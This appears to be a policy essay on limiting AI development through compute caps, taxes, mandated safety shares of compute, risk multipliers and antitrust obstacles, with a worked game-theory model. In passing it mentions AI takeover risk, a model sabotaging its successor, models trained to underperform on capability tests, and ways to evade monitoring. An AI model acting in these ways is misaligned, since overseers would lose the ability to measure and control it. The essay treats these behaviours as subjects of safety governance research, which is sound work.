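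Catching up with an existing model seems to be faster than advancing the frontier. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest training run to reach each level of ability, and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level might fall 60-fold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 13 months. If the compute needed fell 6-fold a year instead, this would take about two and a half years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) concludes that governments would have to keep lowering their compute thresholds, and that holding AI back for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research too.

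### Would a cap change the rate itself?

All these rates come from years when compute was growing quickly, and some improvements bring large gains only at scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. The paper suggests that two such changes could explain most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023. If so, freezing compute would also slow the growth of efficiency. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) predicts that research would yield less under a freeze than past data imply.

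The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, but the conclusions are about runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also notes that models kept improving in the year before its article without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

Efficiency could also improve faster, because a cap on training would leave developers free to use finished models as researchers. Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with both compute and human staff fixed. Efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold, so each doubling of research effort made AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Anything above 2 is enough to sustain acceleration, provided AI also takes over research tasks quickly enough. Progress accelerated in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations,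 though Tadepalli warns that this is not a real probability. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments and training, so it can't be used to estimate how much a cap would slow them.

### DeepSeek and the effect of scarcity

A cap might also push developers to look harder for efficiency. The usual example is DeepSeek's work under US export controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that the controls led Chinese companies to find more efficient training methods, and that "scarcity fosters innovation." Bornstein and Bedi particularly credit activating only part of the model for each piece of text and compressing what the model has to keep in memory.

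RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) rejects this reading. US companies with plenty of chips also constantly improve efficiency, and a shortage of compute limits a developer even as it encourages efficiency. The best-known figure about DeepSeek, the $5.6 million cost of its V3 model, is also misleading. Gregory Allen explained in testimony to Congress that this figure is 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed $2 each, and covers only the final training run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. In remarks quoted in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek what the headlines miss*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimated that the company had a twofold disadvantage in computing power and another twofold disadvantage in data efficiency, so it needed four times the compute to match results. Liang said the company's problem was never money but "the embargo on high-end chips".

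Scarcity probably pushed DeepSeek to look harder for efficiency gains, but nobody can observe what the company would have done with more chips. For a regulator, the size of the effect matters more than whether it exists. Suppose a cap raised the growth of efficiency from 6-fold to 8-fold a year. After three years, capped developers would have made a 512-fold gain instead of a 216-fold one, still far below the 27,000-fold gain without a cap. To offset the cap completely, scarcity would have to raise the rate to 30-fold a year, and nothing in the DeepSeek case suggests an effect that large. But developers outside the cap could copy the new methods and run them on as many chips as they liked.

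### Taxes and caps under uncertainty

Instead of a cap, a regulator could tax each FLOP. If it knew exactly what compute was worth to developers, the choice wouldn't matter much, because either could produce the same amount of training. Without that knowledge, it can set the price with a tax or the amount with a cap, but it can't be sure what the other will be. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out when each is better in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974).

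For example, let one unit be 10^26 FLOP. Suppose the regulator's best estimate is that the x-th unit is worth $(120 − 5x) million to developers, but the true value is equally likely to be $20 million higher or lower. On the best estimate, the tenth unit is worth $70 million. If that unit also does $70 million of expected harm, the regulator should aim for ten units, using either a cap of ten or a tax of $70 million per unit.

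Under the tax, developers use 14 units if compute turns out to be more valuable than expected and 6 if it turns out to be less valuable. Under the cap, they use 10 in both cases, and the permit price is $90 million in the first case and $50 million in the second. Which policy is better depends on how harm changes as compute grows. If every unit does $70 million of harm, the best amounts are 14 and 6, the same as under the tax. If each unit does $15 million more harm than the one before, the best amounts are 11 and 9, much closer to the cap of 10.

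| | Harm per unit is constant | Harm per unit rises by $15m |
|---|---|---|
| Best amount (high value / low value) | 14 / 6 | 11 / 9 |
| Average loss under the tax | $0 | $90m |
| Average loss under the cap | $40m | $10m |

The loss is how much worse off society is than it would be with the best amount. Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, presents Weitzman's general result, which for this case gives the advantage of a tax over a cap as

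σ²(c − b) / 2c².

Here σ² is the variance in the value of compute (20² = 400), c is how fast the value of an extra unit falls (5), and b is how fast the harm from an extra unit rises. The tax is better by $40 million if b = 0, and the cap is better by $80 million if b = 15. The cap is better whenever the harm from an extra unit rises faster than its value falls.

The formula doesn't include the regulator's uncertainty about harm, because a surprise about harm doesn't change what developers do under either policy. But this assumes that surprises about harm are unrelated to surprises about value. In AI they are probably related, since a better algorithm makes compute worth more and also makes the resulting model more capable. If harm per unit were $20 million higher or lower whenever value was, ten units would be best in both cases. The cap would then beat the tax even if harm per unit didn't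 rise with compute.

Economists have mostly used Weitzman's result to argue for taxing carbon. Hill (2024) explains in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty* that climate damage depends on the stock of carbon dioxide in the air, so the harm from an extra tonne changes little with one year's emissions, while the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply. AI might be the opposite case. If models become dangerous past a certain capability, a few extra units of compute could do enormous damage. If the regulator also knows roughly where that point is, a cap set safely below it is much better than a tax, which might let developers overshoot.

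The case for a cap is weaker when nobody knows how much compute would cause a disaster. Suppose that crossing an unknown compute threshold causes a disaster costing $5 trillion, and each additional unit of compute has the same one-in-70,000 chance of crossing it. Each unit then does about $71 million of expected harm. Because this figure is the same for every unit, a tax is better than a cap under the formula, even though the disaster happens at a sharp threshold. If the chance were one in a thousand, each unit would do $5 billion of expected harm, and the regulator should stop all such training by whatever means it has.

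No one has a reliable figure for that chance. Hill objects that Weitzman's result assumes the regulator can assign probabilities to the possible costs and damages. When it can't, a cap has a practical advantage, because the regulator can hold compute near a level that developers have already reached without disaster and raise it in small steps as test results come in. Under a tax, a surge in demand could take developers well past any level they had tried before. Raising the cap gradually only works if the regulator also counts efficiency gains as steps and lowers the cap to offset them.

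### Price floors, ceilings and schedules

A regulator can combine the two tools by adding a price floor and a price ceiling to the cap. The floor is a reserve price like RGGI's, and the ceiling is a promise to sell extra permits at a stated price to anyone who wants them. Suppose the cap is ten permits, the floor is $55 million and the ceiling is $85 million. If compute turns out to be very valuable, the price reaches the ceiling and developers buy an eleventh permit. If it turns out less valuable, the price falls to the floor and they buy only nine. These are the best amounts when harm rises by $15 million per unit, so the combination removes the whole loss.

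Choosing those prices required knowing how fast harm rises, which is what regulators know least about. A price ceiling is also risky when a single company is very rich. If extra permits sell for $85 million each, a developer willing to spend $8.5 billion could buy a hundred of them, ten times the original cap. Limiting the extra permits to a small reserve would prevent this, and in the example a reserve of one is enough.

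The regulator could also announce in advance how the cap will change. To hold capability steady while efficiency grows 6-fold a year, it would have to cut the cap by 83% a year. By comparison, the EU's carbon cap currently falls by about 4% of its baseline each year. Mistakes in the schedule compound. If the regulator plans for 6-fold growth and growth is actually 10-fold, after three years developers can do 4.6 times as much as they can now. If growth is 2.5-fold, they can do only 7% as much.

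*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. This would probably work better than a fixed schedule, because it relies on evidence instead of a forecast. But the adjustment comes only after someone has trained the more efficient model, and developers would have a reason to hide their gains, since disclosing them would shrink everyone's allowance.

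### How the EU corrected its carbon cap

The EU started its carbon market in 2005 without verified records of how much companies emitted. When the first verified figures came out in 2006, they showed that governments had issued more permits than companies needed. The price fell from about €30 a tonne to less than half that within weeks. By the end of 2007 permits were almost worthless, because companies couldn't save them for the next trading period.

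The EU tightened the cap for the second period and let companies save permits from then on, but the financial crisis cut industrial output. By 2013 companies had built up a surplus of about two billion permits, roughly a year's worth of emissions, and the price had fallen below €5. Regulators responded by delaying the sale of 900 million permits. Since 2019, a reserve has automatically withdrawn permits from auctions when too many are in circulation. The price passed €100 in early 2023. Christoph notes that the emissions the market covers have fallen by about 47%, although subsidies for wind and solar power also contributed.

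Two lessons apply fairly directly to compute. A government could require developers to report their compute for a year before it issues any permits, so that it can base the first cap on records rather than estimates. It could also include a rule for withdrawing surplus permits in the original law, so that it doesn't have to win political support again each time demand falls.

The EU took 14 years to get from launching its emissions market to introducing the automatic reserve. An AI regulator would find it harder to wait that long, because any dangerous model trained under a loose cap in those years would still exist afterwards. A cut in compute, unlike a cut in emissions, also loses its effect over time. If efficiency grows 6-fold a year, developers would make up for a 47% cut in training compute in about four months.

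### How banks weighted their own risks

Bank regulators have long used something like risk multipliers. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, so that it can absorb losses. Under the basic international rule, the minimum is 8% of each loan multiplied by a risk weight. A $100 million loan requires $8 million at a weight of 100% and $4 million at a weight of 50%. From 2007, large banks in Europe could use their own models to estimate the risks behind these weights, which gave them a reason to make loans look safe.

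Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied the result in Germany in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. Default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' models had predicted. Compared with loans under the standard rules, loans under the model-based rules had lower risk weights but higher default rates and interest rates. The higher interest rates suggest the banks knew these loans were riskier than they had reported. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos compared different US banks' risk estimates for the same shared loans. Banks that were shorter of capital reported lower risks.

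In 2017 regulators agreed to limit how much banks could gain this way. Under the rule, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. A compute regulator could copy this by refusing to let any multiplier fall below 0.725. Ten permits would then never cover more than 13.8 units of compute, however generous the evaluators were. The regulator could also have two teams assess the same developer separately, which would expose bias as shared loans did.

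The independent evaluators in Christoph's scheme would avoid the banks' most obvious conflict of interest, but they would still depend on developers for access and information. A developer that chose and paid its own evaluator could also look for a lenient one, since a lower multiplier saves money on all its training.

Evaluators would also have much less evidence than bank regulators. Thousands of borrowers default every year, so researchers could tell that the German banks' estimates were too low. If an evaluator decides that a safeguard cuts the chance of a catastrophe from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, the multiplier should in principle fall by 90%. But there is no record of past catastrophes to check that claim against, and the company asking for the discount would usually know the most about the model. A few broad bands, such as 1.5 for developers that fail a published security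 standard and 1 for those that pass, would be cruder but easier to defend.

Even an accurate multiplier would become outdated, because 10^26 FLOP, unlike a bank loan, becomes more dangerous when someone invents a better algorithm. A regulator could raise every developer's multiplier as efficiency improves, which would have the same effect as lowering the cap. Raising it only for the most efficient developers would match risk more closely, but they would then lose much of the benefit of their own discoveries.

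## Could companies be told what share of their compute to spend on safety?

A cap on total compute and risk multipliers both depend on estimates that nobody has. A regulator could avoid part of this problem by telling each company how to divide its compute among serving customers, safety research and developing stronger models, without limiting the total. In summer 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, published a plan of this kind in response to an open letter from more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers.

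### What the employees asked for

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in late July 2026. It had 1,224 signatures by the time Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, on the blog thezvi. The signatories warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed for a coordinated slowdown. They didn't ask for a slowdown now, or mention shares of compute.

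Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that senior executives signed the letter, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed it. By one count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's had signed. The wording helped attract signatures because people could sign without agreeing on whether a slowdown was needed yet. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but it gives little indication of which policy they would accept.

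### Dividing up a company's compute

The AI Futures Project wrote its plan in about a week and calls it tentative. A company would have to devote at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and at least 25% to published safety research. It could use the remaining 5% as it liked, including for training, experiments and running AI agents that do research.

Requiring companies to spend 25% of their compute on safety would be a drastic change. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) includes a sample disclosure in which a developer uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and only 19% for customers. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute during one week in July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute*, 2026). Research is only part of what Anthropic's chips do, so spending 25% of all its compute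 on safety would mean at least a fourfold increase.

The company in the sample disclosure would also need customers for 3.7 times as much compute as before. It would probably have to cut its prices, although Gan cites a filing in which Anthropic says demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply.

A company could get around the customer minimum by having an outside firm use the company's model to generate training data, then buying that data. The chips would be serving a customer while helping to build the next model. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and would place auditors inside each company to check.

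The safety minimum also needs a rule on whether monitoring counts towards it. OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that applied to all of OpenAI's work, monitoring would take up about a sixth of its compute. Counting it towards the 25% would leave much less for safety research, but excluding it would give companies a reason to monitor less.

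### Publication instead of classification

Safety research is hard to define. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, can make it both safer and more useful to customers. The AI Futures Project expects most projects to mix safety and capabilities work, and a company will always know more about them than its regulator does. So auditors would check that the company had published the code and results, rather than judge the purpose of each project.

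The publication requirement is meant to remove the reward for cheating. Suppose a company uses its safety compute to find a better training method. Keeping the method secret would give it an advantage over its rivals, but if it has to publish, they get the method without paying for the compute.

The argument is reasonable, but publication doesn't ensure that companies do useful safety research. It takes away most of the private advantage of capabilities research. A company with more chips than its rivals might still gain the most from a shared method, and it would have a head start until the results came out. Under a minimum, the company has to spend the compute on something, so using it for capabilities costs nothing extra. Publishing capabilities results would also speed up everyone else.

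Requiring companies to publish everything may also make the safety research worse. Companies won't want to use their best models and production code in safety experiments, because publication would reveal their details. Researchers might then study older or simpler systems that don't behave like the ones people are worried about. Some safety results would also be dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way for a model to evade monitoring.

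As a compromise, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish all results and most code, but be allowed to withhold code that reveals a model's architecture if they get approval in advance. Researchers could request further exceptions from auditors, who would see the full records and make sure that any capabilities progress was still published. These exceptions would bring back some of the sorting that publication was supposed to replace. A company could instead donate the compute to outside safety non-profits.

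Larsen and Dean's newer proposal, from November 2026, again relies on classifying research. It caps the share of compute spent on capabilities research, which it defines as any work that improves capabilities at all, even if the work also improves safety. They admit that they can't define this category precisely. The broad definition makes it harder to disguise capabilities work as safety work, but safety projects that also improve capabilities would have to compete with training runs for the capped share.

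### A pilot and a pause

The AI Futures Project wants the government and companies to test its proposals now, especially a rule that companies spend a minimum of 5 to 20% of their compute on safety. The minimum would start near 5%, which is low enough to do little harm even if a company effectively spent all of that compute on capabilities. Regulators would adjust the publication rules until the compute produced safety progress without much capabilities progress, and then raise the minimum towards 25%.

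A 5% minimum might not change spending much. If research takes three-quarters of Anthropic's compute, its July estimate comes to about 4.5% of its total compute. The pilot would mainly test whether companies can publish this work without making it useless.

The group would impose the full limits around the point it calls Automated Coder, when companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts of when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether aggressive limits would be worthwhile today.

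At the other extreme, the government could set the customer minimum at 100%. Any chips that customers didn't use would have to sit idle, so the company couldn't train new frontier models. This amounts to a pause, and it is easier to enforce than a percentage split because auditors don't have to decide how much research is too much. The AI Futures Project sees it as a stopgap. Companies might generate training data in advance for use after the pause, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Safety research would also have no compute unless the government made an exception, and then auditors would again have to decide what counts as safety research.

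### How much would the shares slow progress?

The AI Futures Project modelled the 70% and 25% minimums from Automated Coder onwards. It assumed that companies would spend the remaining 5% on capabilities, and that the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, making the effective share for capabilities 10%. The baseline without limits came from the median forecasts of two of the project's members.

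Gan's model, which uses a scenario from the same group, gives a rough idea of what would happen if a company spent only 10% of its compute on capabilities. At full speed, the company spends half its compute on capabilities and takes 18 months to get from Automated Coder to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental work. Research speed is proportional to the square root of the compute devoted to it, so cutting the share from 50% to 10% reduces speed to √(0.1/0.5), or about 45%, of full speed. But the company's total compute doubles every six months, which gradually makes up for the smaller share.

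To reach the same capability, the company has to do the same amount of research in total. If x is the share spent on capabilities, the time T in months satisfies

√(x/0.5) × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1.

| Share spent on capabilities | Speed compared with a 50% share | Months to the end point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 18 |
| 20% | 63% | 24 |
| 15% | 55% | 25 |
| 10% | 45% | 28 |
| 5% | 32% | 33 |

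Cutting the share from 50% to 10% adds about ten months. If safety research didn't help capabilities at all, the share would be 5% and the delay 15 months, so assuming that it does help shortens the delay by about five months. Growth in total compute shortens it more. If the company's stock of chips stayed fixed, the same cut would stretch the 18 months to 40. A rule about shares is much weaker than a quota because it lets total compute keep growing.

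Larsen and Dean use a different model and estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to negotiate something more durable.

More safety research might reduce risk even without a slowdown. In Gan's scenario, taking compute from customers and spending much of it on safety early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without changing when capabilities arrive. Those percentages depend on untested assumptions about how well safety research works.

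Gan also asks whether customers or capabilities research should give up the compute. Taking it from research delays both better models and the day when research no longer needs its chips and customers can have them. But if research already takes more than about 64% of compute, a cut causes less delay, and research becomes the cheaper source. The one developer whose accounts Gan examines is above that level, which supports the AI Futures Project's choice to take the compute from capabilities research.

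### Slowing down at the wrong time

The AI Futures Project's main objection to its own plan is that a constant share adds most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The organization would rather have that time later, when mistakes would be more dangerous and when more capable AI could help with safety research.

Gan's equation shows the same pattern. With a 10% share, progress that would have taken the first nine months takes 16 months, and progress that would have taken the last nine takes 12. The later stage is more dangerous but slows less, because the company has many more chips by then.

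A regulator could raise the minimum shares over time. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring the capability of companies' internal models and adjusting the minimums to match, although companies might train their models to do badly on the tests. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes a safety share that begins at a set score on a capability index and rises from there. The think tank IFP would wait until automated AI research passed a risk threshold before rewarding companies for moving resources to customers or safety research.

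Waiting makes more sense for the slowdown than for the safety research. Gan finds that safety knowledge is worth more when it comes early, because it reduces all the risk that follows. ptd's proposal sets the trigger at a score of 205, just below the 210 at which the AI Futures Project's model places AI that outperforms top experts. Most of the dangerous period would be over by the time the trigger was reached.

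Another option is to restrict which models companies may use for research. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Compared with fixed shares, this would slow progress less at first and more later. California's SB 27 combines a similar waiting period with its cap on research compute, but leaves the length of the period blank. Lifland and colleagues think the two measures work well together.

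### Limits on risk

The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a set maximum. It could choose the cheapest way to do so. For example, a company that caught a model trying to sabotage its successor could withdraw that model, whereas a required safety share of compute would only slow the company down.

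In the group's example, a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover, and regulation lowers this to around 40%. With three companies, the group suggests limiting the takeover risk from each to roughly 1% a month. That limit looks too loose for a slower takeoff, because the combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. If the takeoff lasted two and a half years, the limit would have to be nearer 0.6% a month.

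No assessor can currently tell a 0.6% chance of catastrophe from a 1% chance. Companies would press for low estimates, as banks did with their risk weights, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A fixed compute share applies to every company equally, and violations are easier to prove. The AI Futures Project still considers risk limits the best system if a government can run them well, but it would begin with compute shares. That order seems right, since auditors can learn to count chips much sooner than to measure the chance of a catastrophe.

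### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known voluntary commitment in July 2023. It promised a new team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to work on how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for compute. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never got close to 20%.

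Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised compute would have been a shrinking share of its total, because the 20% applied only to compute secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, that 20% would be only 2.5% of the total after three years. OpenAI also didn't say how much the team would get in any given year, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the company was behind schedule.

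A minimum share of current compute, measured every few weeks, would fix both problems. Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies start by reporting how they divide their compute and letting outside auditors check the reports. A company could still abandon a voluntary target, but people would notice much sooner.

### Why companies can't simply agree on a share

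A company that limits its own research may lose ground to rivals, so the obvious solution is for all of them to accept the same limit. In September 2026, five state legislators asked for something similar when they urged frontier developers to negotiate a joint framework for pacing development that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

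US antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree on a share among themselves. It generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less or to make their products worse, and an agreement to spend only 5% of compute on better models could look like both. A safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that low bids would lead to unsafe work.

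Subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026 (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the companies agreed to slow down, and that they did so largely on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for cooperation and the leaders of the other three publicly supported it. The complaint also cites the July letter. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

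The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and public statements supporting an idea are fairly weak evidence of one. A signed contract setting compute shares would be much stronger. The companies have also worked together in private. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the three had been cooperating on safety for several weeks by mid-September. Sharing test results is probably easier to defend than jointly limiting research.

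Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the work could begin without one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

A law that set the shares would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. The AI Futures Project says the US government could impose limits with almost no preparation, though it accepts that some may need approval from Congress. A commenter on its blog objects that no federal statute explicitly mentions how companies divide their compute. The president could try the Defense Production Act, but the commenter points out that its purpose is to make factories produce more, and a court might not let the government use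 it to make data centres do less.

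## Would dearer or cheaper compute make developers safer?

A government could change the price of compute instead of telling developers how to divide it. A cap makes compute more expensive because developers have to buy permits as well as chips, while a subsidy makes it cheaper. It isn't obvious which would improve safety, because developers use the same chips to make models more capable and to make them safer. A higher price therefore leaves less compute for both.

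*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a formal model of this choice. The model is too simple to predict what a particular tax or subsidy would do, but it shows which facts the answer depends on.

### Splitting compute between safety and performance

Each developer in the model buys compute at a price r per unit. It uses an amount X_p to improve performance and an amount X_s to improve safety. Its performance is

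p = B × X_p^β.

B is how productive the developer is, and β is how quickly performance grows with compute. If β is 0.5, four times as much compute doubles performance. Its safety is

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

A and α do for safety what B and β do for performance. The last term allows for the possibility that better models are harder to make safe. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves s unless the developer spends more on safety. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on s. θ could even be negative for a product like a self-driving car, which few people would buy unless it was both capable and safe.

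The quantity s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. An s of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of s/(1 + s) = 80%.

A developer's chance of winning the race, q, is its share of everyone's performance added together. With twice the performance of its only rival, it wins two times out of three. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and each developer also loses an amount d. Each developer therefore maximises

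u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p),

where σ is the probability that no disaster happens. In the basic version any developer can cause a disaster, whoever wins. In the other version only the winner can. Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no developer can gain by changing only its own spending.

### The effect of a single price

Putting the formula for performance into the formula for safety gives

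s = (A/B^θ) × X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ).

If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Extra compute makes the developer safer when α is larger than θβ, because the added safety work more than offsets the added performance, and more dangerous when α is smaller. A higher price leads developers to buy less compute, so it improves safety only if θ is larger than α/β.

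For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is θ = 1. A developer starts with 4 to 1 odds of avoiding disaster, an 80% chance, and a higher price makes it halve both kinds of compute. If θ = 1.5, the exponent is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. Halving compute then multiplies the odds by 0.5^(−0.25), or about 1.19, which raises the chance of avoiding disaster to about 82.6%. If θ = 0.5, the exponent is +0.25, and the odds fall to about 3.4 to 1, or a chance of about 77.1%.

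These figures assume that the developer keeps dividing its compute in the same way, but in the full model it would also reconsider that division. The last column of the table shows the full model's solution after the price of compute doubles, for two identical developers that lose only the prize in a disaster (d = 0).

| θ | Compute halved, same division | Price doubled, developers choose a new division |
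|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 82.6% | 81.2% |

The developers' reactions partly cancel the effect of doubling the price of compute. With θ = 1.5, the higher price makes each developer safer, so additional safety is worth less to it, and it cuts the share of its compute devoted to safety from 50% to 46%. With θ = 0.5, each developer raises that share from 33% to 36%. In both cases, each developer's chance of avoiding disaster changes by only a percentage point or two.

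Better algorithms could easily outweigh that. If they make each FLOP six times as useful within a year, for both safety and performance work, the effect is the same as giving everyone six times the compute. With θ = 1.5 and a fixed division, odds of 4 to 1 (80%) would fall to about 2.6 to 1 (72%). A single price rise would delay this by a few months, so to keep developers safe, a tax would have to keep rising or a cap keep falling.

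Governments already make compute cheaper for reasons other than safety. Beijing's city government spends 100 million yuan a year on compute subsidies for companies whose services are based on large AI models, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026). The paper judges such subsidies by their benefit to consumers. If θ is high, a general subsidy could benefit consumers and still make a disaster more likely.

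### Making compute cheaper for one developer

A government could also make compute cheaper for only one developer. In the example with θ = 1.5, each of the two developers has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, so the chance that neither causes one is 64%. If the government halves the price of compute for one developer, that developer becomes very slightly safer, but its rival becomes less safe as it tries to keep up, and the chance that neither causes a disaster falls to about 63%. Halving the price for both lowers that chance to about 62%.

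A very large subsidy has the opposite effect. Jensen and colleagues find that the chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100% as one developer's compute price approaches zero, provided d is above zero. That developer gets so far ahead that it can stop worrying about performance and buy a great deal of safety with its cheap compute. Its rival has little reason to take risks because it has almost no chance of winning, and it still wants to avoid losing d.

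This is a weak argument for creating a national champion. It assumes that developers want better performance only to win, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result no longer strictly holds if developers also want advanced AI sooner for its own sake. The model also leaves out the dangers of giving one company control of the technology. And nobody knows how large the subsidy would have to be, so a government that began paying it and ran short of money could end up with a moderate subsidy, which is harmful.

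The effect of a moderate subsidy on safety depends on which developer gets it. Suppose one developer has a B twice as high as its rival's, so the same compute gives it twice the performance, and the government can halve the price of compute for either. When θ is low, both are willing to invest in safety, and subsidising the weaker developer is usually better because subsidising the leader would widen the gap and push the weaker one to cut corners. When θ is high, both are reluctant to spend on safety. Subsidising the leader is then better than subsidising its rival, because a wider gap takes some pressure off the leader, who is more likely to win. But at the highest values of θ that Jensen and colleagues plot, subsidising neither is safest.

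*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that developers take more risks when they fall behind. If the players in that game could only be always safe or always unsafe, neither would gain by abandoning safety as long as always being unsafe carried at least a 51.5% chance of losing everything. However, a game with fixed payoffs can't show how strongly a real company would react to falling behind.

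### Backing the more cautious developer

The most natural policy is to give cheaper compute to whichever developer cares more about safety. The model supports this only in some cases.

Jensen and colleagues first treat caution as a belief about A, the productivity of safety work. In their example, A is actually 10. One developer knows this, while the other believes A is higher and so overestimates how easy safety is. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the second developer is sufficiently overconfident, subsidising the accurate developer is always better. If their beliefs are closer together, subsidising the overconfident developer can be better. Subsidising the accurate developer is not always better either if any developer can cause a disaster, because the overconfident one remains dangerous even when it loses.

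They also consider a developer that is more cautious because it expects to lose more in a disaster (a higher d). When one developer's d is twice the other's, it is often better to subsidise the less cautious one. Subsidising the cautious developer makes its rival sacrifice safety to stay competitive, and the cautious developer may not be able to make up for this by being safer itself. Subsidising the less cautious developer gives it a lead, which reduces the pressure on it to sacrifice safety. The cautious developer falls behind, but it won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up as its rival would.

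In the auction example, risk multipliers meant that the developer with strong safeguards paid about half as much per unit of compute as the one with weak safeguards, which is close to the half-price subsidy that Jensen and colleagues study. Their results suggest that the developer paying more might respond by cutting safety. But in their model a developer keeps its discount whatever it does, so the model leaves out the incentive to earn a lower multiplier by improving safety. Whether that incentive outweighs the pressure to keep up with rivals depends on how well evaluators can recognise real improvements.

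### How far to trust the results

The formula c^(α − θβ) comes from simple algebra, but most of the other results are not proven. The equations were too complicated to solve in general, so Jensen and colleagues solved the model for many combinations of values and kept a claim if it held every time. They call these claims "robust observations" rather than strict mathematical results. An exception could exist among the values they didn't try.

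They also leave out several things that could change the answer:

- No developer can enter or leave the race. In reality, dear compute might drive some out, which could reduce the pressure on the rest.
- Everyone chooses once, at the same time. Nobody learns from earlier models or reacts to a rival's progress, and there is no benefit from having more time for safety research.
- Compute is the only input. A company facing dearer compute might hire more researchers or buy more data instead.
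- Every developer knows its rivals' abilities and beliefs, and the government knows them too.

The model leaves out time, so a higher price for compute can't give anyone more time in it. This is probably its most serious omission for this subject, because most people who want to limit compute want to slow development down.

### Penalties and rewards between rivals

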